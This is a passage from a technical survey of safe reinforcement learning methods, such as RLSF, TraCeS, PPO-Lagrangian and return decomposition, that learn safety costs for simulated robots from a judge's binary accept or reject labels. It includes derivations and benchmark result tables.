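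In the experiments, whole-episode labels led to a slight overestimate of the cost in Point Circle, where a simulated robot has to circle an area without crossing its boundaries. The overestimate was much larger and performance dropped significantly in Point Goal, where the robot touches small obstacles only briefly. Chirra and colleagues therefore used single-step labels for that task.

An overestimated cost can also persist, because the policy avoids regions that the learned cost wrongly penalises and so never collects the accepted runs that would correct it. The policy does enter regions where the cost is too low, and the judge's rejections then correct the estimate. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why their policies became too cautious when the learner kept only about two rounds of feedback. They also tried raising the threshold by a constant to compensate, which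 improved performance on Car Circle. However, this is known to be safe only if the constant is no larger than the bias, and the bias isn't known in advance.

### Does the error always fall on the safe side?

Treating harmless states as unsafe reduces reward but causes no accidents. Chirra and colleagues state that any policy that meets the threshold under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. In their proof, an unsafe state never occurs in an accepted segment, so $d_g = 0$, the score is 0 and the learned cost is 1. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost. This conclusion depends on several conditions that a real robot may not meet.

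The proof assumes that every state occurs in at least one labelled segment, because the ratio is 0/0 for a state that occurs in none. In practice, the network generalises to such states from similar ones, and it may well classify an unsafe state as safe. Chirra and colleagues found their classifier less accurate on trajectories with many new states, which is why RLSF selects those trajectories for labelling. The guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the robot first meets after training. Even if the labelled segments cover every state, the network could score a narrow unsafe region like the safe states around it, because the formula gives the best score for each state separately, while the network has to fit all states at once.

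The proof also assumes that the judge never accepts a segment containing an unsafe state. Scattered lapses do little harm in practice. If an unsafe state occurs in 100 segments and the judge overlooks it in 10, the state scores at most 0.1 and still incurs a cost. The judge would have to miss it more than half the time for the state to be classified as safe. Systematic blind spots are more dangerous. If a robot arm regularly brushes against something on the side that the camera can't see, the judge may accept all of those runs. The experiments could not reveal this problem because a program with access to the true cost produced all the labels.

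The judge must also reject any run that contains even one unsafe state. If the judge instead tolerates up to 25 unsafe steps per run, unsafe states also occur in accepted runs. An unsafe state that occurs 60 times in accepted runs and 40 times in rejected ones scores 0.6 and is assigned zero cost, a dangerous error because the state is treated as safe. Chirra and colleagues used whole-episode labels only in tasks with a threshold of 0, where their rule fits. When Low and colleagues later tested RLSF against their own method, they labelled prefixes by whether the total cost so far had passed 25. That comparison shows how RLSF performs with a different kind of judge, but it can't confirm or refute the guarantee.

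### TraCeS: a running probability of no violation

Low and colleagues arrive at the product without assuming that a step is safe or unsafe in itself. Let $q_t$ be the predicted probability that no violation has occurred by step $t$, and set $q_{-1} = 1$. Each factor is the ratio of two consecutive probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}, \qquad \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p_t = \frac{q_0}{1} \cdot \frac{q_1}{q_0} \cdots \frac{q_{T-1}}{q_{T-2}} = q_{T-1}$$

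All the intermediate terms cancel. In the five-step run, the third factor is 0.49/0.98 = 0.5. The cancellation holds for any sequence of positive probabilities, so it doesn't require the steps to be independent. Low and colleagues also require every factor to be at most 1, which is the monotone violation assumption again.

They call the factor the step's violation credit, or step credit. A credit between 0 and 1 expresses the model's uncertainty, so 0.5 doesn't mean that the step was half a violation. If the judge is consistent, the true probability is 1 before the violation and 0 from then on, so a perfect model would give a credit of 1 to each step before the violation and 0 to the violation itself. A credit near 1 doesn't prove that a step was harmless. Once a run contains a collision, a second collision can't change the verdict, so its credit may be close to 1.

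The model that produces the credits is called the violation estimator. It carries a summary vector $h_t$ from step to step, which condenses the run so far. At each step:

1. An encoder, which is a small recurrent network, combines the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the summary $h_t$ into a new summary $h_{t+1}$.
2. A decoder compares the old summary with the new one and outputs two numbers, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$.
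3. The program draws a number $U_t$ from the log-normal distribution with these parameters, which means that $\ln U_t$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. It then sets $\ln p_t = -U_t$.

Since a log-normal number is always positive, the credit lies between 0 and 1. With $\mu_t = -0.37$, for example, the median of $U_t$ is 0.69 and the median credit is 0.5. If $\sigma_t = 0.5$, one standard deviation either way gives credits of about 0.32 and 0.66. Low and colleagues use this spread to decide which runs to send to the judge. The summary is tiny because the encoder has two layers with only four numbers each.

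The estimator minimises the exact cross-entropy loss, the kind that Chirra and colleagues found unworkable on whole trajectories. Low and colleagues don't compare the gradients of the two methods, but they space their labels evenly along the run, which probably helps because the earliest labels belong to very short prefixes. If each credit is 0.99, their product is 0.82 after 20 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000, so rejecting the short prefix still has a strong effect when rejecting the full run has almost none.

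They also sum logarithms and clamp each $\ln p_t$ at $-7$, so no single step can multiply the probability by less than about 0.0009. The total isn't clamped and could still reach $-7{,}000$ in a 1,000-step run. The clamp's exact value doesn't seem critical, since average costs stayed within the benchmark's limit on all four tasks where Low and colleagues loosened it to $-10$.

### The likeness to survival analysis

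Statisticians use the same product to describe how long patients survive or machines keep running. The hazard at step $t$ is the probability that the death or breakdown happens at that step, given that it hasn't happened before. The step credit is 1 minus the hazard, so the third step of the five-step run has a hazard of 50%. Low and colleagues mention this "survival-style structure" only in passing, but it suggests another way to use checkpoint labels.

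A checkpoint resembles a visit to the clinic. If a scan is clear in March and shows a tumour in June, the tumour appeared at some point in between. Statisticians call such data interval-censored. For a run that the judge accepts up to step 20 and rejects up to step 40, they would maximise the probability that the violation fell between the two checkpoints:

$$q_{20} - q_{40} = q_{20}\left(1 - \frac{q_{40}}{q_{20}}\right)$$

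The expression in brackets contains only the credits of steps 21 to 40, so the rejection raises costs in that interval and nowhere else.

Low and colleagues treat each labelled prefix as a separate example instead. The rejection at step 40 therefore raises the costs of the first 20 steps too, even though the judge has already accepted them, and the acceptance at step 20 has to lower them again. The rejections at steps 60, 80 and so on follow automatically from the one at step 40, but they also raise the costs of steps after the violation until the estimator becomes confident. The interval version should locate violations more precisely when the labels are correct, but Low and colleagues report no test of it.

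### Why the estimator needs a memory

In Low and colleagues' benchmarks, a run is acceptable if it has at most 25 unsafe steps. The same unsafe action in the same state therefore leaves the run acceptable if it is the fifth unsafe step, but makes it unacceptable if it is the twenty-sixth.

A product of factors that depend only on the current state and action can't represent this rule, under which the true verdict flips from accept to reject at the 26th unsafe step. If every unsafe step looks the same, each one gets the same factor, which has to be about 0.973 for the predicted probability of acceptance to fall below one half between the 25th and 26th. The prediction then falls gradually, from 0.76 after 10 unsafe steps to 0.507 after 25, 0.493 after 26 and 0.26 after 50.

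An estimator with a memory can count unsafe steps, so it can give each of the first 25 a credit near 1 and the 26th a credit near 0. It could also learn that a judge excuses a swerve only if the driver signalled beforehand. But this puts all the blame on the 26th step, although the first 25 used up the allowance. The estimator finds the step at which the verdict changed, while a person asked what went wrong might well point to an earlier one. The robot's policy also needs the memory's summary of earlier steps as an input, because it can't otherwise distinguish its fifth unsafe step from its twenty-fifth.

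Counting doesn't strictly require a memory, as Low and colleagues' own baseline shows. They knew of no earlier method that learned without either the cost or the threshold, so they built a simple one for comparison. A network without memory estimates a cost $\hat{C}(s_t, a_t) \geq 0$ for each step, and training also fits a single threshold $\hat{b}$:

$$P = \sigma\Big(\hat{b} - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat{C}(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

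Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With a cost of 10 per unsafe step and a threshold of 255, the predicted probability is 0.993 after 25 unsafe steps and 0.007 after 26. The benchmark labels come from exactly this kind of sum, so the cost-plus-threshold model has the right form for them. It still did worse than TraCeS on most of the tasks, so the problem must be in training rather than in what the model can represent. The benchmarks don't include rules that would require the memory, where the verdict depends on order or context that the current state doesn't show.

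Low and colleagues suspect that the baseline performs worse because its threshold and total cost can shift together. Adding the same constant to both leaves every prediction unchanged. Checkpoint labels should restrict this shift, since the extra cost would have to build up before the first checkpoint and then stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) has no free threshold. It treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, and fixes that run's estimated cost at 0.

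### Return decomposition

The problem of dividing one result among many steps is older than its use in safety. Return decomposition methods spread an episode's total reward, called the return, over its steps so that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. These methods need a number from every episode, while RLSF and TraCeS need only verdicts on some episodes.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a recurrent network to predict the final return at every step of an episode. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction, so the rewards add up to the overall change, just as the step credits in TraCeS multiply to the final probability. If acceptance counts as a return of 1, and the predictions match the probabilities in the five-step run, the rewards are 0, −0.02, −0.49, −0.015 and 0. The third step stands out whether the changes are measured as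 differences or with logarithms. When the probability is already low, however, a small difference can correspond to a large surrogate cost. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 is a difference of 0.01 but a surrogate cost of 0.69.

RUDDER and TraCeS also predict different things. Suppose a car brakes too late at step 30 and hits an obstacle at step 35. RUDDER forecasts the final result, so a good forecast drops at step 30, when the collision becomes unavoidable. TraCeS estimates whether a violation has already happened. If the judge accepts the run up to step 34, the credit should drop at step 35, and policy training has to attribute that drop to the late braking. With a single label at the end of the run, however, the estimator may place the drop at any step that helps to predict the verdict, not necessarily at the collision.

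The step that gets credit for the rejection may even come after the collision. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. If a dented bumper stays visible until the end of the run, a network can predict the rejection from the last state alone and give the collision no credit. They deal with this by giving the network the changes between consecutive steps, so the dent is in the input only at the step where it first appears. TraCeS reads the full state at every step, so it could have the same problem. Checkpoint labels should reduce it, because the estimator has to predict a rejection soon after the collision as well as at the end.

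*RUDDER* also gives a reason to prefer a recurrent network to one without memory. A network without memory predicts the return afresh from every state, so each small error looks like a reward or a penalty. A recurrent network tends to keep its prediction until something important happens, and errors that two consecutive predictions share cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm raised final scores in 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered them in 23, with the clearest gains where rewards came late.

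If RUDDER's redistributed rewards don't add up to the true return, it adds the difference as an extra reward at the end of the episode. Every episode keeps its true total, so a poor decomposition slows learning but doesn't change the best policy. The safety methods lack this safeguard. If a judge labels only one run in twenty, the robot has no true total for the other nineteen, and errors in the learned cost can change which policy is best.

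*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) applies this idea of equal totals to safety, using a fixed set of recorded runs. Each run's step costs must add up to 1 if the run contains an unsafe transition and to 0 if it doesn't. The paper's formal set-up assumes an expert who can identify the first unsafe transition in each run, which is more information than a whole-episode judgement provides.

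Other methods drop the recurrent network and fit a reward for each state and action by least squares, as Efroni and colleagues did for small tables. If a neural network predicts these rewards, it has to evaluate all 1,000 steps of a 1,000-step run to use a single return. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reduces this work by drawing $K$ of the run's $T$ steps at random and multiplying the sum of their predicted rewards by $T/K$. This sampling also penalises rewards that vary within a run, most strongly at $K = 1$ and not at all at $K = T$.

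At $K = 1$, the best fit gives each step the average return of the runs that contain it, divided by $T$. IRCR, an older method, works this way, and *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes it as spreading the return uniformly over the steps. If the return is 1 for an accepted run and 0 for a rejected one, the average is the share of those runs that were accepted. The fitted value then matches RLSF's score except for the division by $T$ and the treatment of repeated visits, so the average for the harmless state with 30 acceptances and 50 rejections is again 0.375.

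That resemblance is the best defence of RLSF's crude averaging. Ren and colleagues point out that returns are far fewer than steps, so many sets of step rewards fit the data, and some are useless for training a policy. In their experiments, the penalty on variation was crucial to good performance. A robot may likewise learn better from a biased but steady estimate than from an exact fit to too few verdicts. In randomized return decomposition, $K$ adjusts this trade-off, whereas RLSF can only change the segment length, and shorter segments mean more work for the judge.

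### What each method must know in advance

| Method | Feedback | What the designer must know or assume | What a step's value depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF | Accept or reject for each segment | The threshold; every state–action pair is safe or unsafe in itself; one unsafe state is enough for a rejection | Current state and action |
| TraCeS | Accept or reject for prefixes or whole runs | A violation can't be undone | The run so far, through the summary |
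| Cost plus threshold | Accept or reject for prefixes or whole runs | The verdict depends on a sum of step costs | Current state and action |
| RUDDER | A numeric return for every episode | No particular formula for the return | The run so far, through the network's memory |
| Randomized return decomposition | A numeric return for every episode | The return is roughly a sum of step rewards | Current state and action |

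RLSF needs a threshold for how many unsafe steps are tolerable. If no unsafe step is acceptable, the threshold is 0. Otherwise, the designer has to choose it. TraCeS doesn't need this threshold, but its designer still has to choose the share of runs that must be acceptable, which Low and colleagues set at 90% in their main experiments.

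## Training a policy against the learned constraint

RLSF and TraCeS both use their learned costs to train the robot's policy with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. The robot then makes new runs with the updated policy, the judge labels some of them, and the cycle repeats.

### One round of training

In TraCeS, a round goes like this:

1. The robot runs its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
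2. Once the store is full, the program picks the trajectories with the most uncertain surrogate costs, asks the judge to label them and empties the store.
3. The program refits the violation estimator to the new labels together with older ones. Without the older ones, the network would tend to forget what it had learned from earlier runs.
4. The estimator assigns a surrogate cost to every step of the latest runs, whether or not the judge has labelled them.
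5. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy, using the task reward and the surrogate costs.

Low and colleagues refit the estimator only when they have at least 20 newly selected trajectories, so the policy often trains on costs from an older estimator. TraCeS adds little computation. On the two tasks they timed, it took 4.0% and 4.4% longer than PPO-Lagrangian for the same number of steps.

The first round needs an initial estimator. In the main experiments, Low and colleagues pretrained one on recorded trajectories from a public dataset, and the estimator correctly predicted 89% to 97% of held-out labels before policy training began. Their reported label counts cover only the trajectories used for retraining, so the total labelling effort was larger. On four tasks they also started with an untrained estimator. Average costs still ended below the benchmark's limit of 25, but the policies performed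 worse overall.

RLSF alternates in the same way between collecting labels and updating its classifier and policy.

### PPO-Lagrangian

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves a policy in small steps. After a batch of runs, it estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected from that state. A separate network, the critic, predicts the expected outcome. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update.

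The Lagrangian version adds a second critic for cost and puts a price on cost, the multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$. OmniSafe, the open-source library on which Low and colleagues based their code, combines the reward advantage $A^R$ and the cost advantage $A^C$ as follows:

$$A = \frac{A^R - \lambda A^C}{1 + \lambda}$$

Suppose a risky shortcut has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the combined advantage is 0.5, so the shortcut becomes more likely. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 lowers the combined advantage to −0.25, so the shortcut becomes less likely.

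The multiplier itself changes after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - b)\big)$$

Here $J_C$ is the average cost per episode in the latest runs, $b$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. While the average cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises, which increases the penalty on unsafe actions. Once the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero.

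PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty weight during training instead of having the designer fix it in advance. The weight rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so the method involves violations during training. The designer must also choose the weight's starting value and step size. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large value for either can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations.

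### RLSF's threshold and what happens when it is relaxed

In RLSF, the cost of a run is the number of steps that the classifier marks as unsafe, and the limit is the threshold that the designer already knows. Harmless steps that the classifier wrongly marks as unsafe also count towards the limit, so Chirra and colleagues tried raising it by a constant $\delta$.

If a policy runs into $\beta$ false alarms per episode on average, its learned cost is its true cost plus $\beta$. Keeping the learned cost within $b + \delta$ then guarantees only that

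$$\text{true cost} \leq b + \delta - \beta$$

The original guarantee therefore holds only while $\delta \leq \beta$. But $\beta$ is unknown, and it changes during training because it depends on both the policy and the classifier. With a threshold of 0 and an allowance of 10, there is no room for real violations while the policy triggers at least 10 false alarms per episode. If later labels correct the classifier and only 2 false alarms remain, the same allowance permits 8 truly unsafe steps per episode.

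Larger allowances worked better on Car Circle, but choosing an allowance for a real robot would require some measure of safety other than the learned cost, such as new human judgements of the trained policy.

### From an acceptability rate to a cost limit

TraCeS has no known threshold to give to PPO-Lagrangian. Instead, the designer chooses an acceptability rate $d$, the share of runs that the judge should accept:

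$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[\Psi(\tau)] \geq d$$

Since $\Psi$ is 1 for an accepted run and 0 for a rejected one, its average is the probability of acceptance. At $d = 0.9$, the judge should accept at least nine runs in ten. A designer needs to know the units in which the judge implicitly measures danger to set a cost threshold, but not to choose $d$.

PPO-Lagrangian needs a limit on a sum of step costs, so Low and colleagues convert the requirement into that form. They first replace the unknown verdict with the estimator's predicted probability $P(\tau)$, the product of the step credits, and require $\mathbb{E}[P(\tau)] \geq d$. This substitution is sound only if the estimator is accurate on the current policy's runs.

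They then take logarithms and apply Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

$$\ln \mathbb{E}[P(\tau)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\ln P(\tau)] \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tilde{C}_t\Big], \qquad \tilde{C}_t = -\ln p_t$$

If the right-hand side is at least $\ln d$, so is the left-hand side. It is therefore enough to require

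$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tilde{C}_t\Big] \leq -\ln d$$

This is an ordinary CMDP constraint, with the surrogate cost in place of the unknown cost and a limit of $-\ln d$. At $d = 0.9$ the limit is 0.105.

### How cautious the limit is

The new constraint is stricter than the original, sometimes by a wide margin. Suppose the estimator gives 19 of a policy's 20 episodes a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.01. The average is 0.95, which is above 0.9. But the bad episode has a surrogate cost of 4.6, so the average surrogate cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit. The multiplier therefore rises and pushes the policy to be more cautious.

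Suppose another policy has a probability of 0.9 for each of its 20 episodes. Its average probability is lower, at 0.9, but its average surrogate cost is 0.105, so it just meets the limit. The constraint penalises a few clear failures more heavily than slight doubt about every episode.

The rejection rate that $d$ allows therefore depends on how confident the estimator is. If accepted runs have a surrogate cost of 0 and rejected runs have a surrogate cost of 7, the limit allows rejections in only 1.5% of runs, although the designer asked for no more than 10%. A perfect estimator would give rejected runs a probability of 0 and therefore an infinite surrogate cost, so the limit would allow no rejections.

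Low and colleagues prove that the gap between the two sides of Jensen's inequality is at most $\mathrm{Var}(P)/(2\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the lowest probability that the estimator can give to a run. They describe this bound as a worst-case diagnostic, and it has little practical use. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it is 233 for the 20 episodes above, whose actual gap is 0.18. Low and colleagues also expect the gap to shrink as the estimator becomes more stable. But the variance in the formula is between runs, and the gap shrinks when the runs become alike. If a policy makes some clearly good runs and some clearly bad ones, a stable estimator gives them very different probabilities and the gap stays large.

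This caution protects only against the averaging step. If the estimator gives a probability of 0.99 to a run that the judge would reject, the constraint still treats that run as almost certainly acceptable.

Low and colleagues varied $d$ on four tasks, with 1,000 labelled trajectories in each training run. The table shows the average true cost of the resulting policies, which should be at most 25.

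| $d$ | Limit $-\ln d$ | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 20.5 | 26.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 27.3 | 49.1 | 30.5 | 41.0 |

As $d$ falls from 0.99 to 0.8, the limit grows 22-fold, but the true cost changes much less. A confident estimator could explain this, because clear rejections would use up the limit quickly at any of these settings. The results don't show whether a policy trained for 90% acceptance achieves it, because Low and colleagues report the average cost on these tasks, not the share of acceptable runs.

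### What discounting does to the limit

The derivation above counts all steps equally. But for continuing tasks, Low and colleagues discount the surrogate costs, as standard implementations do, and their experiments use a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. The discounted total is never larger than the undiscounted total, so a policy can satisfy the limit on the discounted total while its undiscounted total exceeds the limit that Jensen's inequality requires.

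The difference is large in long episodes. A surrogate cost of 7 at step 500 is multiplied by $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$, so it adds only about 0.05 to the discounted total. If every episode went well until that step and then received this cost, the predicted probability of acceptance would be below 0.1% in every episode, yet the discounted total would be less than half the limit of 0.105. A single cost of 7 fits within the limit from step 418 onwards, and the MuJoCo tasks, such as Ant and Hopper, last 1,000 steps.

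How much this matters depends on where the discounting happens. PPO also discounts when it calculates advantages, but it counts from each action rather than from the start of the episode. The penalty for a violation at step 500 keeps about 90% of its weight for an action ten steps earlier, but less than 2% for an action 400 steps earlier. Late violations can therefore correct the actions just before them, provided that the multiplier $\lambda$ is above zero. If $\lambda$ were also updated using the discounted total, it could fall to zero while the judge rejected every run.

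OmniSafe's standard PPO-Lagrangian avoids this problem, as far as its documentation shows. It updates the multiplier from the average episode cost in its log before it updates the policy. In OmniSafe's off-policy component, that episode cost is an undiscounted sum of step costs. The on-policy component, which PPO uses, logs a quantity of the same name. OmniSafe also stores the original costs separately from the normalised ones it uses for training. This separation matters for TraCeS too, because its training normalises costs and a limit of 0.105 is meaningful only in the original units.

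TraCeS can't use this part of the library unchanged, though. The standard version adds up the simulator's own costs, the oracle costs that TraCeS must not have access to. Low and colleagues had to substitute their surrogate costs, but they don't state whether the sum that updates the multiplier is discounted. Anyone reimplementing the method should use the undiscounted sum, because the acceptability guarantee requires it.

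### Why the policy must see the estimator's memory

In RLSF, the cost of a step depends only on the current state and action, so ordinary policy and critic inputs are sufficient. In TraCeS, the cost also depends on $h_t$, a summary of the run so far. Low and colleagues therefore give $h_t$ to the policy, which becomes $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t)$, and to the critic that predicts future surrogate costs. The reward critic takes only the state as input, because the reward in these tasks doesn't depend on earlier steps.

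In the benchmarks, an unsafe shortcut has almost no surrogate cost early in a run but causes a rejection if it is the 26th unsafe step. Without the summary, a critic would predict roughly the same cost in both cases, somewhere between the two correct values, and a policy would take the shortcut equally often in both. The summary lets the robot take the shortcut early and avoid it later.

The policy needs the summary $h_t$ at every step, so the estimator's network that produces it has to run on the robot even after training. During training, each refit of the estimator also changes this network, so the same history may then produce a different summary. Refitting makes the costs more accurate, but it could also make training less stable because the policy has to adjust to the changed summaries.

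### Choosing which episodes to label

RLSF sends a trajectory to the judge if it contains enough states that are new to the labelled data. In continuous control almost every state is new in its exact numbers, so Chirra and colleagues first turn each state into a short binary code by a technique called SimHash:

$$\phi(s) = \mathrm{sgn}(As)$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ is a random direction, and the corresponding bit records whether the state points towards it or away from it. Two states 10 degrees apart agree on any one bit with 94% probability, but on all bits of a 20-bit code with 32% probability, so longer codes separate states more finely.

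The program counts how often each code has appeared in labelled trajectories. A state whose code has a count of zero is novel, and a trajectory with at least $e$ novel states goes to the judge. (The pseudocode in the paper prints the test the wrong way round. As printed, it would never select a first trajectory, because all the counts start at zero.)

The method needs no preset labelling budget, because requests for labels become rarer as the robot encounters fewer new states. The number of labelled trajectories ranged from about 650 in Blocked Swimmer, where a simulated swimmer must not pass a certain point, to about 7,900 in Point Goal. Chirra and colleagues compared selecting trajectories by novelty, by the classifier's uncertainty and at random, using a similar number of labels for each. Novelty worked best and random selection worst. Each result averages only three training runs.

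The codes depend only on the direction of the state vector, so doubling every sensor reading leaves the code unchanged. Chirra and colleagues also count states without actions, because including actions made results worse, so a dangerous new action in a familiar state doesn't by itself count as novel. A harmless state that often occurs in rejected runs can also remain misclassified long after it has stopped being novel.

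TraCeS selects trajectories by the estimator's own uncertainty. Because each step's surrogate cost is a random draw, the total for a trajectory has a mean and a standard deviation. The program ranks trajectories by the ratio of the two, called the coefficient of variation:

$$\mathrm{CV}(\tau) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}[\tilde{C}_t]}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\tilde{C}_t]}$$

With $\sigma_t = 0.5$ at every step, a trajectory whose cost falls entirely on one step has a coefficient of 0.53. If 100 steps share the cost equally, their random errors largely cancel and the coefficient is 0.053. The rule therefore favours trajectories in which a few uncertain steps account for most of the cost, and those are plausible places to look for a violation.

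Ranking runs by the coefficient of variation of their total cost does not specifically favour borderline runs. Multiplying all the costs by the same number leaves the coefficient unchanged, so a total of 0.001 ± 0.0005 ranks as high as 0.7 ± 0.35. The predicted probability of acceptance stays at about 99.9% in the first case but runs from 35% to 70% in the second, so the learner would gain far more from the judge's verdict there. Ranking by the spread of the probability would distinguish the two.

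Low and colleagues tested the rule against random selection on 12 tasks, with 1,000 labelled trajectories each. With random selection, the average cost exceeded 25 on two tasks, reaching 31.1 on Hopper and 30.8 on BallRun, compared with 18.0 and 24.3 with the coefficient. On the other ten, both rules kept the average cost below 25. The coefficient gave a higher average reward on 10 of the 12 tasks and a lower average cost on 7, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. The coefficient seems to help on some difficult tasks and make little difference elsewhere.

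Neither paper experimentally compares novelty and the coefficient of variation within the same method, but the two should catch different mistakes. An estimator can be wrong with high confidence about a situation absent from its training data, and a novelty count would flag that situation regardless of the estimator's confidence. The coefficient can flag a trajectory made up entirely of familiar states. Neither rule selects runs at random, so the share of labelled runs that the judge accepts is not an estimate of the policy's acceptability rate. Measuring that rate requires a separate random sample of runs.

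### Learning without a separate cost model

Some methods skip the step costs and train the policy to resemble accepted runs and differ from rejected ones. In SIM, a method by Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, a run counts as good if the judge accepts it and its reward is high, and as bad if the judge rejects it or its reward is too low. Let $\rho^\pi$, $\rho^G$ and $\rho^B$ describe how often each state–action pair occurs under the current policy, in the good runs and in the bad runs. SIM then solves

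$$\max_\pi \; \mathrm{KL}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\rho^\pi + \rho^G) \,\Big\|\, \rho^B\Big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ. The policy scores well when it and the good runs, taken together, mostly visit states that bad runs seldom visit.

SIM's definition of a good run mixes reward and safety, so Chirra and colleagues built a variant, Safe Distribution Matching (SDM), that separates them. In SDM, whether a run is good depends only on the judge's verdict, and the policy maximises the task reward plus the divergence multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. They compared both methods with RLSF. The table gives the average reward, followed by the percentage of steps that violated the constraint, on four tasks with a threshold of 0.

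| Task | SIM | SDM | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 22.3; 35.2% | 36.2; 11.4% | 36.4; 1.9% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 2.2; 13.3% | 87.0; 92.8% | 16.1; 0.01% |
| HalfCheetah | 257; 0% | 3,032; 59.4% | 2,113; 0.06% |
| Hopper | 990; 0% | 1,098; 0% | 1,409; 0.29% |

SIM and SDM had a verdict on every run, about ten thousand in all, whereas RLSF used about 650 to 4,100 labelled runs on these tasks. SIM was either unsafe or very slow. On Blocked Swimmer and HalfCheetah, SDM earned high rewards by largely ignoring the constraint. One likely reason is that SDM's objective puts limited weight on safety and, unlike a Lagrange multiplier, doesn't increase that weight while the judge keeps rejecting runs. SIM did much better with access to the true cost, earning a reward of 46.1 with 0.43% violations on Point Circle, but this result comes from the best of several training runs, whereas the table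 shows averages.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) introduces PreSa, a method that trains a policy without a cost model or new runs. It learns from a fixed set of recorded segments, arranged in pairs. For each pair, a person says which segment did the task better and whether each one was safe. PreSa scores a segment by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under a reference policy, and the logistic function turns this score into a probability that the segment is safe. A score of 2 gives a probability of 88%, which matches a "safe" label much better than an "unsafe" one.

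Training fits the policy to the preferences while requiring the average probability of the correct safety label to stay above a chosen level. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this constraint, as in PPO-Lagrangian. The policy therefore has to make the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely.

This constraint resembles the acceptability rate in TraCeS, but it applies to how well the policy's action probabilities sort the recorded segments rather than to how many of the robot's future runs a judge would accept. A policy could sort 95% of the segments correctly and still lead the robot into situations that none of them contain. The advantages are that training causes no new accidents and that the policy has no learned cost function whose errors it could exploit.

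Gong and colleagues report that PreSa consistently met the safety limits on simulated robot and driving tasks, with higher rewards than other methods that use the same kinds of feedback. It was at least as safe as offline methods that had the true reward and cost. With real human feedback on driving, it completed more of the task and drove safely more often than a method that learns separate reward and cost models. These results come from a closely connected group of researchers, as Gong and Kumar also developed TraCeS and Varakantham worked on RLSF and SIM.

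### Restricting actions during training

All the trial-and-error methods above are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) presents LoBiSaRL, which is designed to keep the robot safe throughout training as well. At every step, LoBiSaRL estimates how each action would affect safety later in the episode and takes only actions that are safe by a conservative estimate. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every state–action pair in every episode is then safe. The guarantee does not require knowing the dynamics in advance, and the dynamics may be random.

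LoBiSaRL's guarantee requires binary safety labels for individual state–action pairs rather than whole episodes, so the algorithm does not have to identify which of a thousand steps caused a rejection. The guarantee also assumes that safety follows a generalised linear model, in which a weighted sum of features determines the probability that a pair is safe, much as the logistic model of Chatterji and colleagues does for whole trajectories. If the features leave out something that matters, such as whether the road is wet, the proof no longer applies. Further assumptions allow the algorithm to infer how an action affects future safety. In experiments, Wachi and colleagues found LoBiSaRL safer than existing methods, without a significant loss of reward.

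## What the simulations and the small human study found

Most of the evidence for RLSF and TraCeS comes from experiments in which a program judged simulated robots. The program makes no mistakes unless the researchers add them, so these experiments show what the methods can learn from ideal labels. Only one small study used a human annotator.

Few of the experiments tested learning from a single label per episode. Chirra and colleagues used such labels on seven of their fourteen tasks, and Low and colleagues ran a side experiment with them on four of their twelve.

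### RLSF: whole-episode labels on the simpler tasks

The seven tasks with whole-episode labels all have a threshold of 0, so the judge rejects a run for a single unsafe step. In four of them, the robot must stay within a region. In the other three (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), it must stay below half the top speed that an unconstrained policy reached. Both violations are visible in a single state.

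Chirra and colleagues trained RLSF six times per task and compared its average with the best single run of PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost, a demanding comparison. They report that RLSF earned at least about 80% of that run's reward on 7 of 11 benchmark tasks. With whole-episode labels, it reached 94% on Walker2d and 83% on Hopper, but 71% on Blocked Swimmer and 65% on Car Circle.

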